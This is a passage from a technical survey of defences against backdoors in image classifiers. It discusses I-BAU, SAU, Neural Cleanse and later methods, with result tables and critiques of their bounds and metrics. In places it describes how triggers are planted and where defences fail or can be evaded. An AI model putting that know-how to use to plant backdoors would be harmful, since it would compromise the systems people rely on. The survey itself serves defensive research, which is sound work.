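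For neural networks, Zeng and colleagues treat the shared δ as extra weights in the first layer and adapt a known bound for ordinary training. They conclude that more clean images improve generalisation, but the printed bound doesn't support this. The bound divides by *n*, but one factor grows with the size of the whole data matrix, roughly as √*n*, and the constant for the first layer contains another √*n*. These cancel the division and leave a factor of ln *n*, so the bound grows slowly with more data.

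The I-BAU paper's experiment on network width also fits its theorem less well than the paper suggests. After repair, the gap between training and test error was 0.35 points for ResNet-18, 0.27 for GoogLeNet and 0.24 for DenseNet-121, whose widest layers have 512, 832 and 1,024 units. The paper presents this narrowing gap as agreement with the theorem, but the theorem's guarantee weakens as width increases. The three networks also differ in many ways besides width. The case for I-BAU therefore rests on its experiments.

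### Single-target and all-to-all results

Zeng and colleagues planted backdoors in a small VGG network by poisoning 20% of the training data. They repaired it with 5,000 clean images from the test set and measured the result on the rest. Besides BadNets and Blend, they tested two invisible triggers, one limited in how many pixels it changes (ℓ₀) and the other in the overall size of the change (ℓ₂). They also tested two Trojan triggers, a square and a watermark, whose patterns the attacker optimises, and the Smooth trigger, which avoids the high-frequency traces that many triggers leave in an image. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR in per cent, before and after I-BAU.

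| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ASR | GTSRB accuracy | GTSRB ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 84.94 → 83.35 | 98.28 → 12.30 | 97.69 → 99.38 | 99.18 → 3.32 |
| Blend | 84.82 → 82.30 | 99.78 → 12.96 | 97.44 → 98.89 | 99.91 → 5.01 |
| ℓ₀ invisible | 85.36 → 84.08 | 100 → 9.54 | 97.72 → 99.24 | 100 → 0.42 |
| ℓ₂ invisible | 85.26 → 83.48 | 100 → 7.48 | 97.57 → 97.75 | 99.91 → 0.45 |
| Smooth | 85.34 → 83.46 | 99.24 → 18.30 | 97.87 → 98.96 | 99.89 → 0.22 |
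| Trojan square | 84.76 → 83.18 | 99.66 → 9.82 | 98.12 → 99.04 | 99.98 → 5.11 |
| Trojan watermark | 84.92 → 83.58 | 99.96 → 3.42 | 97.84 → 99.44 | 100 → 2.55 |
| All-to-all | 86.38 → 80.34 | 85.02 → 10.46 | 97.10 → 99.13 | 95.42 → 0.04 |

Across the seven single-target attacks on CIFAR-10, the mean ASR after I-BAU was 10.5%, and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. On GTSRB, the mean ASR was 2.4% and accuracy rose, probably because the 5,000 clean images were new training data. Fine-pruning, which used the same images, also raised accuracy there.

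The CIFAR-10 figures depend on an unusual stopping rule. For each attack, Zeng and colleagues report I-BAU's ASR at the point where its accuracy had fallen to about that of the most effective competing defence. This makes the comparison fair, but a defender with one suspect network has no such reference point. On GTSRB, where accuracy was not sensitive to further training, they ran 100 rounds.

Among single-target attacks, I-BAU did worst against the Smooth trigger, leaving an ASR of 18.30%, just under the 20% at which Zeng and colleagues count a defence as having failed. Fine-pruning left 9.44% on the same attack but failed on the other six, leaving at least 89% on each. The trigger alone doesn't seem to explain I-BAU's weaker result, because on GTSRB I-BAU reduced the ASR of the same kind of backdoor to 0.22%.

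At the other extreme, the 3.42% for the Trojan watermark may be too low. If the test includes images of the target class, as the 10% benchmark implies, they make up a tenth of the total, and the network can have labeled at most about a third of them correctly once they carried the watermark. It would then have learned to avoid the target label when the watermark is present, rather than to ignore the watermark.

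Repairing the network after the all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy more, by six points, and left an ASR of 10.46%. The repaired network misclassifies about 20% of clean images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, only about 2% of images would receive the label the attacker wants, so part of the backdoor probably still works. But the three trigger-reconstruction defences did far worse. Two left an ASR of at least 56%, and the third found no trigger.

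### Seven triggers in one network

Zeng and colleagues also planted all seven triggers in the same network, each with its own target label. On CIFAR-10, I-BAU reduced the average ASR from 98.37% to 12.96%, with individual triggers between 6.92% and 18.64%. But clean accuracy fell from 85.96% to 77.44%, five times the average loss for a single trigger. They again chose the stopping point to match the best competitor, neural attention distillation. That method fine-tunes one copy of the network and trains the suspect network to match the copy's internal attention patterns. Distillation left a slightly lower average ASR of 10.93% at almost the same accuracy, so I-BAU had no advantage here.

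I-BAU did better than all six competitors on GTSRB, with an average ASR of 4.18% and an accuracy of 99.09%. Attention distillation reduced accuracy to only 10.83%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to its standard preprocessing, which includes random image flips that change the meaning of some traffic signs.

Repairing the seven-trigger model took more than 200 rounds on CIFAR-10, whereas repairing a model after a single-target attack usually took one. The Trojan triggers were among the easier ones for I-BAU to find, and Zeng and colleagues suggest that optimising a trigger may make it easier to remove.

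### Speed, stability and settings

For single-target attacks, I-BAU took an average of 6.82 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 7.84 seconds on GTSRB to bring the ASR below 20%. The fastest competitors were fine-pruning on CIFAR-10, at 45 seconds, and attention distillation on GTSRB, at 79 seconds. I-BAU was therefore about 7 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 10 times faster on GTSRB, less than the "more than 13×" stated in the paper's abstract. Zeng and colleagues needed more rounds for the same experiments on two other models of graphics card, so a defender can't safely copy their number of rounds.

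In the 20 BadNets runs, ASR fell faster and more smoothly with I-BAU than with the alternating method. This comparison doesn't isolate the hypergradient's contribution, because the alternating method also used the older perturbation algorithm. A better test would keep I-BAU's inner search and drop only the indirect term. Shafahi and colleagues had already trained robust networks without an indirect term, by alternating single gradient steps on the weights and on a shared δ. They used the full training set and 80,000 steps, so their result may not carry over to a short repair, but it suggests that alternation is not inherently unstable.

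I-BAU was less sensitive to the poisoning rate than the other methods. When Zeng and colleagues lowered the rate for the Trojan watermark from 20% to 5%, the ASR after repair was 9.78%. When they lowered it further to 0.5%, the ASR was 13.08%. Accuracy was above 83% in both cases.

They tested the norm bound with the same trigger on GTSRB. Bounds larger than the watermark's size of 8.74 repaired the model effectively with little effect on accuracy. They therefore recommend a large bound, since the defender doesn't know the trigger's size. But I-BAU hardly changed accuracy on GTSRB in any of their experiments, so the test is weak evidence of how much a large bound would reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10.

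### Triggers that no single pattern can reproduce

I-BAU adds the same δ to every image, but some triggers change each image differently. WaNet's trigger, for example, warps the image, so the change at each pixel depends on the pixels around it. Shifting a row of four pixels with values (0, 0, 1, 1) one place to the right gives (0, 0, 0, 1), which lowers the third value by 1. The same shift turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into (1, 1, 1, 0), which raises the third value by 1. No single δ produces both changes, and their average is zero. A pasted white square isn't strictly additive either, since the change depends on the pixels it covers, but a single δ can approximate it much better.

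Zeng and colleagues tested four attacks that depart from the additive form, all on CIFAR-10. The table gives percentages before and after repair.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 94.36 → 92.86 | 99.62 → 10.80 |
| Input-aware | 87.28 → 86.46 | 99.20 → 9.58 |
| Whole image replaced by a Hello Kitty picture | 83.82 → 82.12 | 100 → 0 |
| Hidden trigger, 90 rounds | 73.41 → 84.06 | 89.00 → 0.23 |

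The WaNet and input-aware results are the most informative because neither trigger is a fixed pattern, yet in both cases the ASR fell to about the 10% benchmark while accuracy dropped by less than two points. Zeng and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work. One possible explanation is that the shared δ only has to produce values inside the network similar to those the trigger produces, even if the two look different. Training against δ may then weaken the same route to the target label.

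The other two cases are weaker evidence. The replacement attack is tested on one picture, so its ASR can only be 0% or 100%. The picture also belongs to none of the ten classes, so the repaired network has no correct label to restore. The hidden-trigger attack is non-additive only in how the attacker makes the poisoned images, using optimised noise. Its ASR was only 18.30% at its original settings, so Zeng and colleagues had to raise the permitted noise from 16 to 50 to get a working backdoor. The larger noise reduced the network's clean accuracy, which I-BAU then restored almost to its original 84.60%.

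A later test also suggests that additivity doesn't determine whether I-BAU works. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, I-BAU left an ASR of 2.80% on WaNet but 46.40% on Blend, even though Blend mixes the same pattern into every image.

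## Unlearning adversarial examples shared with the backdoored model

I-BAU applies the same perturbation to every clean image. Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) instead finds a separate perturbation for each image, so it can also imitate triggers that differ from image to image. "Shared" means that the original backdoored network and the copy under repair make the same mistake on a perturbed image.

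An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. A triggered image is similar, but it relies on a backdoor that the attacker planted in the network in advance. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via Connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that a backdoored network's adversarial examples behave much like its triggered images. This similarity suggests that ordinary adversarial training on the clean set could repair the network.

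*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tried this on a Blend backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet. It compared the ASR with the adversarial risk, which is the share of images outside the target class that some permitted perturbation can make the network misclassify. The adversarial risk was 96.41 points higher. Since it cannot exceed 100%, the ASR was below 4%, while nearly every image still had a harmful perturbation. Most of the errors that adversarial training was meant to correct therefore had little to do with the backdoor, and the training lowered clean accuracy considerably.

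### From backdoor risk to shared examples

Let *h*₀ be the original network and *h* the copy under repair. For an image *x* with correct label *y*, a perturbed image *x* + ε is a shared adversarial example if

*h*(*x* + ε) = *h*₀(*x* + ε) ≠ *y*.

A perturbed image of a frog is a shared adversarial example if the original network and the copy both classify it as a plane. It isn't shared if the original network classifies it as a plane and the copy classifies it as a ship, or if only the copy misclassifies it.

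Wei and colleagues use this definition to bound the ASR of the repaired network. Take an image on which the trigger worked originally, so that *h*₀ gives the triggered version the target label. The attack still works after the repair only if *h* gives it the target label too. The triggered image is then a shared adversarial example, provided that the set of permitted perturbations includes the trigger's change. Images on which the trigger failed originally need separate treatment, because the repair might make them vulnerable. For these, the bound counts any adversarial example. This gives

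ASR ≤ sub-adversarial risk ≤ adversarial risk.

For images where the trigger originally worked, the middle quantity excludes perturbations that fool only the copy or fool the two networks in different ways. If the original ASR was 100%, the quantity includes only shared examples.

The bound can be loose even when its assumption holds. It counts an image if any permitted perturbation makes both networks give the same wrong label, whether or not that label is the target. The main experiments allow each pixel value to change by up to 0.2, more than six times the usual limit of 8/255 in adversarial training. Many of the resulting errors may be unrelated to the trigger.

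Even 0.2 is too small for some triggers. The largest pixel change averages 0.67 for a white BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 for SSBA. The guarantee therefore covers neither attack, although SAU repaired the models backdoored by each.

A defender can't compute the sub-adversarial risk because it depends on the trigger and the target label. Wei and colleagues therefore count only shared examples, and do so for every image, as if the trigger had always worked. This lowers the risk by at most the original attack's failure rate. That limit is about 3 percentage points for an attack success rate of 97%, but 26 points for an all-to-all BadNets network with a success rate of 74%.

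They also include images from the target class, which can lower the measured risk. With ten equal classes, if half the images in the other nine have shared examples and none in the target class do, the measured risk is 45% instead of 50%. The quantity SAU minimises is therefore no longer strictly an upper bound. The theory also covers only the images in the clean set and doesn't show that the repair will work on new ones.

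### One round of SAU

Write *p*₀ and *p* for the class probabilities from the original network and the copy, and CE for the usual classification loss. With the published settings, the search looks for the perturbation εᵢ of image *x*ᵢ that maximises

0.005 [CE(*p*(*x*ᵢ + εᵢ), *y*ᵢ) + CE(*p*₀(*x*ᵢ + εᵢ), *y*ᵢ)] − JS(*p*(*x*ᵢ + εᵢ), *p*₀(*x*ᵢ + εᵢ)).

The first part rewards perturbations that fool both networks. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much their probabilities differ, so subtracting it rewards agreement. The repair then minimises

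(1/*N*) Σᵢ [CE(*p*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) + *P*(*x*ᵢ + εᵢ)],

where *P* = −log(1 − *p*ỹ(*x*ᵢ + εᵢ)) if the original network's answer ỹ is wrong, and 0 if it is right. This is a bilevel problem, since the outer loss depends on the solution of an inner one. It isn't a minimax problem like ANP's or I-BAU's, because the two levels use different losses.

The copy starts with the original's weights. Each round then runs as follows.

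1. Take a batch of clean images and start a perturbation for each.
2. Take five gradient steps on the perturbations. Each step moves every pixel value by 0.2 in the direction that raises the inner objective, then clips the total change to between −0.2 and 0.2.
3. Record the original network's answer to each perturbed image.
4. Update the copy's weights to lower the outer loss, holding the perturbations fixed.

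In the first round the two networks are identical, so any perturbation that fools one also fools the other, and the divergence term has no effect. The term starts to matter as the copy changes, because it keeps the search near mistakes the copy still shares with the original.

The penalty *P* lowers the probability of the original's wrong answer but doesn't raise that of the correct one. Suppose the original classifies a perturbed image of a frog as a plane. If the copy gives "plane" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.30. If the copy gives "plane" a probability of 0.05, the penalty is about 0.05, whether its most probable answer is "frog" or "ship". Only the loss on unperturbed images trains the copy to give correct labels.

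Wei and colleagues tested the search and the penalty separately on Tiny ImageNet, running each version five times, for 20 epochs each time. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR as percentages. Standard unlearning means training on the perturbed images with their correct labels.

| Search | Unlearning | BadNets | Blend | Low-frequency trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | SAU's penalty | 50.60 / 0.27 | 51.47 / 1.02 | 51.31 / 0.72 |
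| Shared | Standard | 37.21 / 0.30 | 38.35 / 1.77 | 36.68 / 0.17 |
| Standard | SAU's penalty | 53.05 / 28.57 | 53.16 / 69.22 | 52.57 / 68.65 |
| Standard | Standard | 46.66 / 2.48 | 46.39 / 38.03 | 46.69 / 13.68 |

The shared search accounts for most of the fall in ASR, and the milder penalty preserves 13 to 15 points of clean accuracy. SAU's learning curves were much steadier than those of standard adversarial training. SAU alternates between updating the perturbations and updating the weights, without a hypergradient, so its steadiness is further evidence that alternation alone doesn't make a repair unstable.

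### One perturbation per image or one for all

Separate perturbations for each image can represent both fixed triggers and triggers that vary with the image, such as those of the input-aware attack and SSBA, but training against these perturbations usually reduces clean accuracy more. SAU limits this loss by using the backdoored network to select which mistakes to unlearn.

In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, SAU lowered mean clean accuracy from 91.04% to 90.41%, while I-BAU lowered it to 88.87%. On Tiny ImageNet, SAU lowered it from 56.28% to 52.51%, and I-BAU lowered it to 52.62%. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of separate perturbations, because I-BAU also differs from SAU in not using the original network once the repair begins. Wei and colleagues show that their bound also works with a single perturbation for all images, but they don't test that version.

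Each of SAU's search steps runs and differentiates both networks, and the defender has to keep the original in memory. I-BAU searches with one network but then needs an iterative solver to compute the hypergradient. On CIFAR-10, SAU took an average of 44 seconds to bring the ASR below 5% with clean accuracy above 85%, and I-BAU took 47. On Tiny ImageNet the times were 263 and 621 seconds, but Wei and colleagues recorded the full running time whenever a method missed its target, so I-BAU's longer time there partly reflects its failures.

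### Results on seven attacks

The main experiments used the BackdoorBench implementations, a PreAct-ResNet18 (a variant of ResNet-18), a 10% poisoning rate and 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images. Besides the ASR, Wei and colleagues report robust accuracy (R-ACC), the share of triggered images that the repaired network classifies correctly. Both measures exclude images from the target class. All figures are percentages.

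| Attack | ASR before | I-BAU: ASR / R-ACC | SAU: ASR / R-ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03 | 1.21 / 88.88 | 1.53 / 88.81 |
| Blend | 99.92 | 13.99 / 53.23 | 6.14 / 64.89 |
| Input-aware | 98.26 | 63.36 / 32.70 | 1.27 / 88.54 |
| Low-frequency | 99.28 | 21.83 / 64.37 | 4.18 / 81.54 |
| SIG | 98.27 | 1.28 / 55.19 | 1.67 / 57.96 |
| SSBA | 97.86 | 2.17 / 77.28 | 1.79 / 85.83 |
| WaNet | 89.73 | 3.37 / 89.10 | 1.02 / 90.28 |
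| Mean | 96.91 | 15.32 / 65.82 | 2.51 / 79.69 |

ANP left a mean ASR of 32.84% in the same test, with its pruning threshold fixed at 0.4. SAU's biggest advantage over I-BAU was on the input-aware attack, where a single perturbation should approximate the trigger poorly. But I-BAU did well on WaNet and worse on Blend, so the shape of the trigger explains only part of the difference.

SAU also worked when one network contained two backdoors with different target labels. Across six such pairs, the mean ASRs fell to 2.40% and 0.57%. Against all-to-all versions of the seven attacks, it reduced the mean ASR to 1.56%.

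An attacker who expects SAU could use adversarial training while planting the backdoor, to make harmful perturbations harder to find. Wei and colleagues tried this with three attacks, and SAU still reduced the mean ASR to 2.44%. But they trained only against perturbations of up to 8/255, so the test doesn't show how well SAU would work against an attacker who trained against perturbations as large as those SAU uses.

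On Tiny ImageNet, SAU left an ASR below 1% on five attacks but 85.75% on WaNet. Wei and colleagues attribute the WaNet result to the size of the warp, which changes pixel values by up to 0.348 on average, beyond the limit of 0.2. Size can't be the whole explanation, because SSBA changes them by up to 0.43 on average and SAU still reduced its ASR to 0.11%. Wei and colleagues suggest that a trigger outside the limit may still have a shared adversarial example with a similar effect inside the network. In a BadNets illustration, the internal features of a triggered image were at a distance of 38.75 from those of a shared example and 80.55 from those of an unshared one.

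The kind of perturbation seems to matter more than its size. When Wei and colleagues replaced the added pixel changes with small spatial distortions, WaNet's ASR on Tiny ImageNet fell to 0.7%, but the ASR was 99.81% for BadNets and 79.72% for SSBA. Choosing at random among four kinds of perturbation for each batch kept the ASR below 0.5% for all three attacks. Clean accuracy was 2 to 3.5 points lower than with standard SAU, which is a reasonable trade-off for a defender who doesn't know what form the trigger takes.

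### Escaping the target label without recovering the right one

In an experiment in the first version of Wei and colleagues' paper, SAU reduced the BadNets ASR from 99.98% to 0.00% on a VGG-19 trained on Tiny ImageNet with 5% of the data poisoned. The repaired network classified 39.95% of clean images correctly but only 6.27% of triggered ones. It gave the other 94% or so of triggered images a wrong label that was not the target label.

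The same thing happened on other data sets. The table compares that case with results at a 10% poisoning rate. All figures are percentages, measured after repair with SAU.

| Data set and network | Attack | Clean accuracy | ASR | R-ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | BadNets | 89.31 | 1.53 | 88.81 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | BadNets | 86.71 | 0.08 | 32.77 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | SIG | 84.87 | 0.11 | 10.82 |
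| GTSRB, VGG-19 | Input-aware | 96.48 | 0.01 | 11.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-19 | BadNets | 39.95 | 0.00 | 6.27 |

In the first row, the trigger has almost no effect on the repaired network. In the others, the trigger no longer produces the attacker's chosen answer but still causes a wrong one on most images. An attacker who only wants a car to miss a stop sign would still succeed against the repaired GTSRB network about 89% of the time.

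SAU's penalty is a likely cause of the low R-ACC for BadNets, since any label other than the original network's wrong answer satisfies it. The BadNets patch hides too little of the image to explain the low score, and Neural Cleanse reached an R-ACC of 88.01% on the same CIFAR-10 VGG-19 network, with a slightly higher ASR of 1.00%. For triggers that cover the whole image, such as SIG's, the trigger itself may also make the picture harder to recognise, even for a network without a backdoor.

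Wei and colleagues' summary score hides this failure. It is called the defence effectiveness rating (DER), and is defined as

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1]/2.

The repair with an R-ACC of 6.27% has a DER of 97.26% because the DER formula doesn't account for the labels that triggered images receive. SAU's low ASR and large recovery gap in Dunnett and colleagues' comparison fit the same pattern. R-ACC is therefore the better test of whether the trigger still affects a network's predictions, though it can't show whether further training would restore the backdoor.

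### Later uses and a related approach

IMS, from 2025, uses a similar search, in which the inverse-masked network takes the place of the copy under repair.

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, which Yang, Xu and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, describes a method that, like SAU, pushes a network away from a suspect wrong answer. Logit-margin repulsion does this on clean images, without perturbing them, using the logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. It isn't a revision of SAU, and the paper's experiments don't include SAU.

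The defender first unlearns the clean task, as in RNP, and takes the class that the damaged network favours as the target label *c*. Starting again from the backdoored network, the defender applies a penalty to each clean image from another class:

max(0, *z*꜀ − max over *j* ≠ *c* of *z*ⱼ + 3),

where *z*ⱼ is the logit of class *j*. If a frog scores 6 for "frog" and 4 for "plane", a trigger that adds 2.5 to "plane" changes the answer. The penalty is 1 and disappears once the gap reaches 3, at which point the same trigger fails. A trigger that adds 20 would still work, so the method depends on the training also weakening the trigger's effect.

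Two other terms preserve normal behaviour. One is the usual classification loss on images outside class *c*, and the other is a smaller margin that keeps each image's correct label scored above the other labels. The defender then finds the inputs to the final layer whose weights for class *c* changed most, prunes them, and fine-tunes the network to restore accuracy on that class.

With 1% clean data on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues reduced the mean ASR of nine attacks from 96.80% to 0.53%, while clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point. The mean ASR was 15.94% with I-BAU and 13.56% with RNP. They also tested three backdoors that stay dormant until someone compresses the network by rounding its weights or pruning it. When they repaired the network before compression, the mean ASR after compression was 0.72% with their method and 32.25% with I-BAU.

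In an ablation on BadNets, the ASR was 92.70% after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the penalty on class *c* reduced it to 69.57% with a margin of 1 and to 4.84% with a margin of 10. Yang and colleagues also plotted the errors of one repaired network on the 10,000 test images. It made 386 errors without the trigger and 387 with it. Unlike SAU's VGG-19 networks, that network had learned to ignore the trigger almost completely. But the method suppresses a single class, so it has no obvious way to repair an all-to-all backdoor, which SAU can handle.

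## Reconstructing a trigger and training the model to ignore it

I-BAU and SAU train a network to resist the most damaging perturbations. Trigger reconstruction searches more narrowly, for a small change that makes the network assign every image one particular label. The defender then fine-tunes the network on images that contain this change but keep their correct labels. Zeng and colleagues treat this trigger unlearning as a special case of their minimax problem.

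### The search in Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, introduced the standard form of the search in 2019. They describe a trigger by a pattern *p*, which holds colours, and a mask *m*, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel position. The mask determines how much of the pattern replaces the original image *x*:

stamped image = (1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ *p*.

For a candidate label *c*, the defender solves

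min over *m*, *p* of (average over clean *x* of *L*(*f*((1 − *m*) ⊙ *x* + *m* ⊙ *p*), *c*)) + λ‖*m*‖₁.

The first term is low when the network gives stamped images the label *c*. The second penalizes large masks, since ‖*m*‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels covered.

Without the penalty, the search would not help the defender find the backdoor, because every label has a "trigger" that works. For example, a mask could cover the whole image with a picture of a frog, and any network would classify the result as a frog. On CIFAR-10 this mask has a size of 1,024, so its penalty at λ = 0.01 is 10.24, while the penalty for a 3×3 patch is 0.09. If both bring the classification loss close to zero, the search selects the patch. For a label without a backdoor, the smallest mask that works is usually larger.

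The defender doesn't know the target label, so they repeat the search for every label and compare the mask sizes. The computation required therefore grows in proportion to the number of classes, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out.

### How the outlier test picks a label

Neural Cleanse treats a label as suspicious if its mask is unusually small. It measures this with an anomaly index, for which *BELT* (2023) gives the formula:

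index = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD).

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. An index above 2 counts as evidence of a backdoor.

The table applies the test to invented mask sizes for ten labels.

| Labels targeted | Mask sizes | Median | MAD | Index |
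|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 58, 62, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 84, 90 | 71 | 8 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 8, 9, 10, 62, 65, 70, 72, 75, 84, 90 | 67.5 | 12 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 62, 70, 75, 84, 90 | 36.5 | 28 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 62, 70, 75, 84 | 10.5 | 2 | 0.8 |

With one target, the mask of size 9 is 62 below the median, and 62 / (1.4826 × 8) = 5.2. The test still works with three targets. With five, the sizes fall into two equal groups, so the typical distance from the median is large and no single size stands out. With six, most masks are small, so the unusual labels are the four without a backdoor, which the test doesn't flag because their masks are large.

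*Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that, on CIFAR-10, a network with several target labels had a maximum index of 1.65, compared with 1.32 for a clean network. This is weak evidence about the effect of having several targets, because the single-target version scored only 0.81. The test evidently missed those triggers for another reason as well.

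All-to-all attacks cause a different problem, because their trigger never sends all images to a single label, which is what the search looks for.

*BELT* describes a model with an index above 2 as more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, which overstates the test's reliability. If the mask sizes of clean labels follow a normal distribution, each has about a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median. If the labels are also independent, a clean network has about a 21% chance of a false alarm with ten labels and 63% with 43.

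In a larger test, *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) found that Neural Cleanse ranked the true target first in only 35.1% of backdoored networks. K-Arm, a later method that divides its search among the labels more efficiently, did so in 79.6%. The attacks included WaNet, which no mask and pattern can reproduce exactly. Neural Cleanse also needs careful configuration, which may explain part of its low score. A small mask can also be a natural feature of the class, such as the aeroplane shape that *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows for the CIFAR-10 plane label.

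After reconstructing a trigger, Neural Cleanse can repair the model by trigger unlearning or by pruning. For unlearning, the defender stamps the trigger on only some of the clean images used for training. Pruning removes the neurons that respond much more strongly to stamped images than to clean ones. It depends more directly on the reconstructed trigger activating the same neurons as the true one, because any backdoor neuron that the reconstructed trigger does not activate stays in the network.

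### Richer descriptions of the trigger

Later methods keep the two stages but change the output of the first. Neural Cleanse reconstructs one pattern for the suspected label, although many patterns may activate the same backdoor. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) instead train generator networks to produce a distribution of working patterns. The repair stage stamps samples from this distribution on clean images and trains the network on them with the correct labels, so the network can't lower its loss by learning to ignore just one pattern.

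*Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (2022) introduces BAERASER, which also uses a generator to recover a distribution of trigger patterns. BAERASER then repairs the model by gradient ascent, raising the loss on stamped images that carry the target label while limiting the damage to normal behaviour.

Both methods still describe the trigger as a pattern in the pixels. Wang, Mei and colleagues object in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that this misses triggers such as a change of image style, which alters every picture differently. Their method, FeatureRE, searches for a transformation of the image that produces a common change in the network's internal features. Unicorn, a 2023 method from the same group, also learns the space in which the attacker applied the trigger, so the defender doesn't have to choose between pixels, features and other representations in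 advance. FeatureRE and Unicorn both learn a transformation that can turn any clean image into a triggered one.

In BTI-DBF, introduced in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (2024), the defender first uses a mask, as in BAN, to separate the features that classify clean images correctly from the rest. They then train a generator to alter images so that the useful features stay almost the same while the others change as much as possible. This avoids a separate search for each label. The defender then uses the generator's images for trigger unlearning.

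### Reconstructing the change inside the network

Iwahana and colleagues don't reconstruct an image trigger at all. They estimate the trigger-activated change (TAC) in the layer just before the classifier. If *x̂* is a clean image's representation in this layer and **w**ₖ holds the classifier's weights for class *k*, they look for the shortest vector **s**ₖ that moves every clean image into class *k*:

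min ½‖**s**ₖ‖² subject to (**w**ₖ − **w**ⱼ)·(**s**ₖ + *x̂*ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every image *i* and every other class *j*.

For example, suppose there are only two classes and **w**ₖ − **w**ⱼ = (3, 4). If the clean image furthest from class *k* has a score gap of −10, the shortest vector that closes the gap is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Iwahana and colleagues argue that backdoor training moves the target class's boundary closer to clean images of other classes. If this shift halved the gap to −5, the length would fall to 1.

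This search is much easier than the one in Neural Cleanse. The final layer is linear, so the problem is convex and has one best answer, whereas a search over pixels can get stuck on a poor answer. Only the worst image for each competing class matters, which reduces 22,500 constraints to nine with 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. But the published constraints omit the classifier's bias terms, so the vector may not move every image into the target class if those terms are large.

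The defender computes **s**ₖ for each class and converts the lengths into *z*-scores across the classes. In networks with a backdoor, the target class had the lowest score in all 18 combinations of six attacks and three data sets. On CIFAR-10, the target class scored between −2.35 and −2.92, while the lowest score in a clean network was −1.48.

The cut-off depends on the data set. Iwahana and colleagues used −2 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but −3.5 for Tiny ImageNet, where a clean network reached −2.45 and would have failed the test at −2. A defender without a clean network for comparison would have to guess the cut-off.

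The test also works poorly when an attack has more than one target class. If two of ten classes have equally short vectors, neither can score below −2, however long the other eight vectors are, so the CIFAR-10 test would miss both. Iwahana and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

For the repair, they fine-tune the network with the loss

(1/*n*) Σᵢ [*L*(*x̂*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) + β *L*(*x̂*ᵢ + **s**, *y*ᵢ)],

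where **s** is the vector for the suspected class. The network must give each image its correct label both before and after the shift. The method therefore needs neither the true trigger nor a reconstructed image trigger. It assumes that the trigger causes roughly the same internal change in every image.

The table gives the mean results for six attacks, with 5% of the training data as the clean set. All figures are percentages, and clean accuracy is in parentheses.

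| | No repair | FT-SAM | SAU | Latent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.71 (93.73) | 2.02 (92.86) | 1.14 (89.96) | 2.43 (92.24) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.54 (92.20) | 6.46 (90.25) | 2.59 (88.15) | 1.73 (89.40) |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 98.95 (94.23) | 34.09 (94.57) | 0.09 (92.85) | 2.39 (93.94) |

On Tiny ImageNet, the latent-change method left a mean ASR of 0.41% and lowered accuracy from 62.16% to 58.88%. Its advantage is that it performs consistently across data sets, though it does not get the best score on each. Iwahana and colleagues state that it outperformed all other defences in both ASR and accuracy on ResNet-50, but FT-SAM and fine-pruning kept higher accuracy there. The method's worst single result was an ASR of 10.88% on the CIFAR-10 BadNets backdoor.

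Iwahana and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with pruning, using the same reconstructed vector to choose which neurons to prune. Neural Cleanse offers a similar choice. On CIFAR-10, pruning left a mean ASR of 46.02%, and pruning followed by ordinary fine-tuning left 47.87%. For BadNets, pruning lowered the ASR to 37.74%, but fine-tuning then returned it to 100%. On Tiny ImageNet, however, pruning plus fine-tuning left a mean ASR of 0.17%, slightly lower than the main method. Training the network against the reconstructed change was more reliable than removing neurons, though not better in every case.

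Identifying the target class mainly protected accuracy. When they instead used a random class's vector at each training step, the mean ASR on CIFAR-10 rose only from 2.43% to 4.73%, while accuracy fell from 92.24% to 90.62%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell by five points. This version might handle attacks with several targets, since it doesn't need to identify a single target class, but they tested it only on single-target attacks.

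### Repairing through a low-rank adapter

Arazzi and Nocera use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, both to find the target and to repair the network. LoRA freezes a layer's weight matrix *W* and learns an addition *BA*, where *B* and *A* are narrow matrices. For a 512×512 layer and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 8,192 parameters instead of 262,144.

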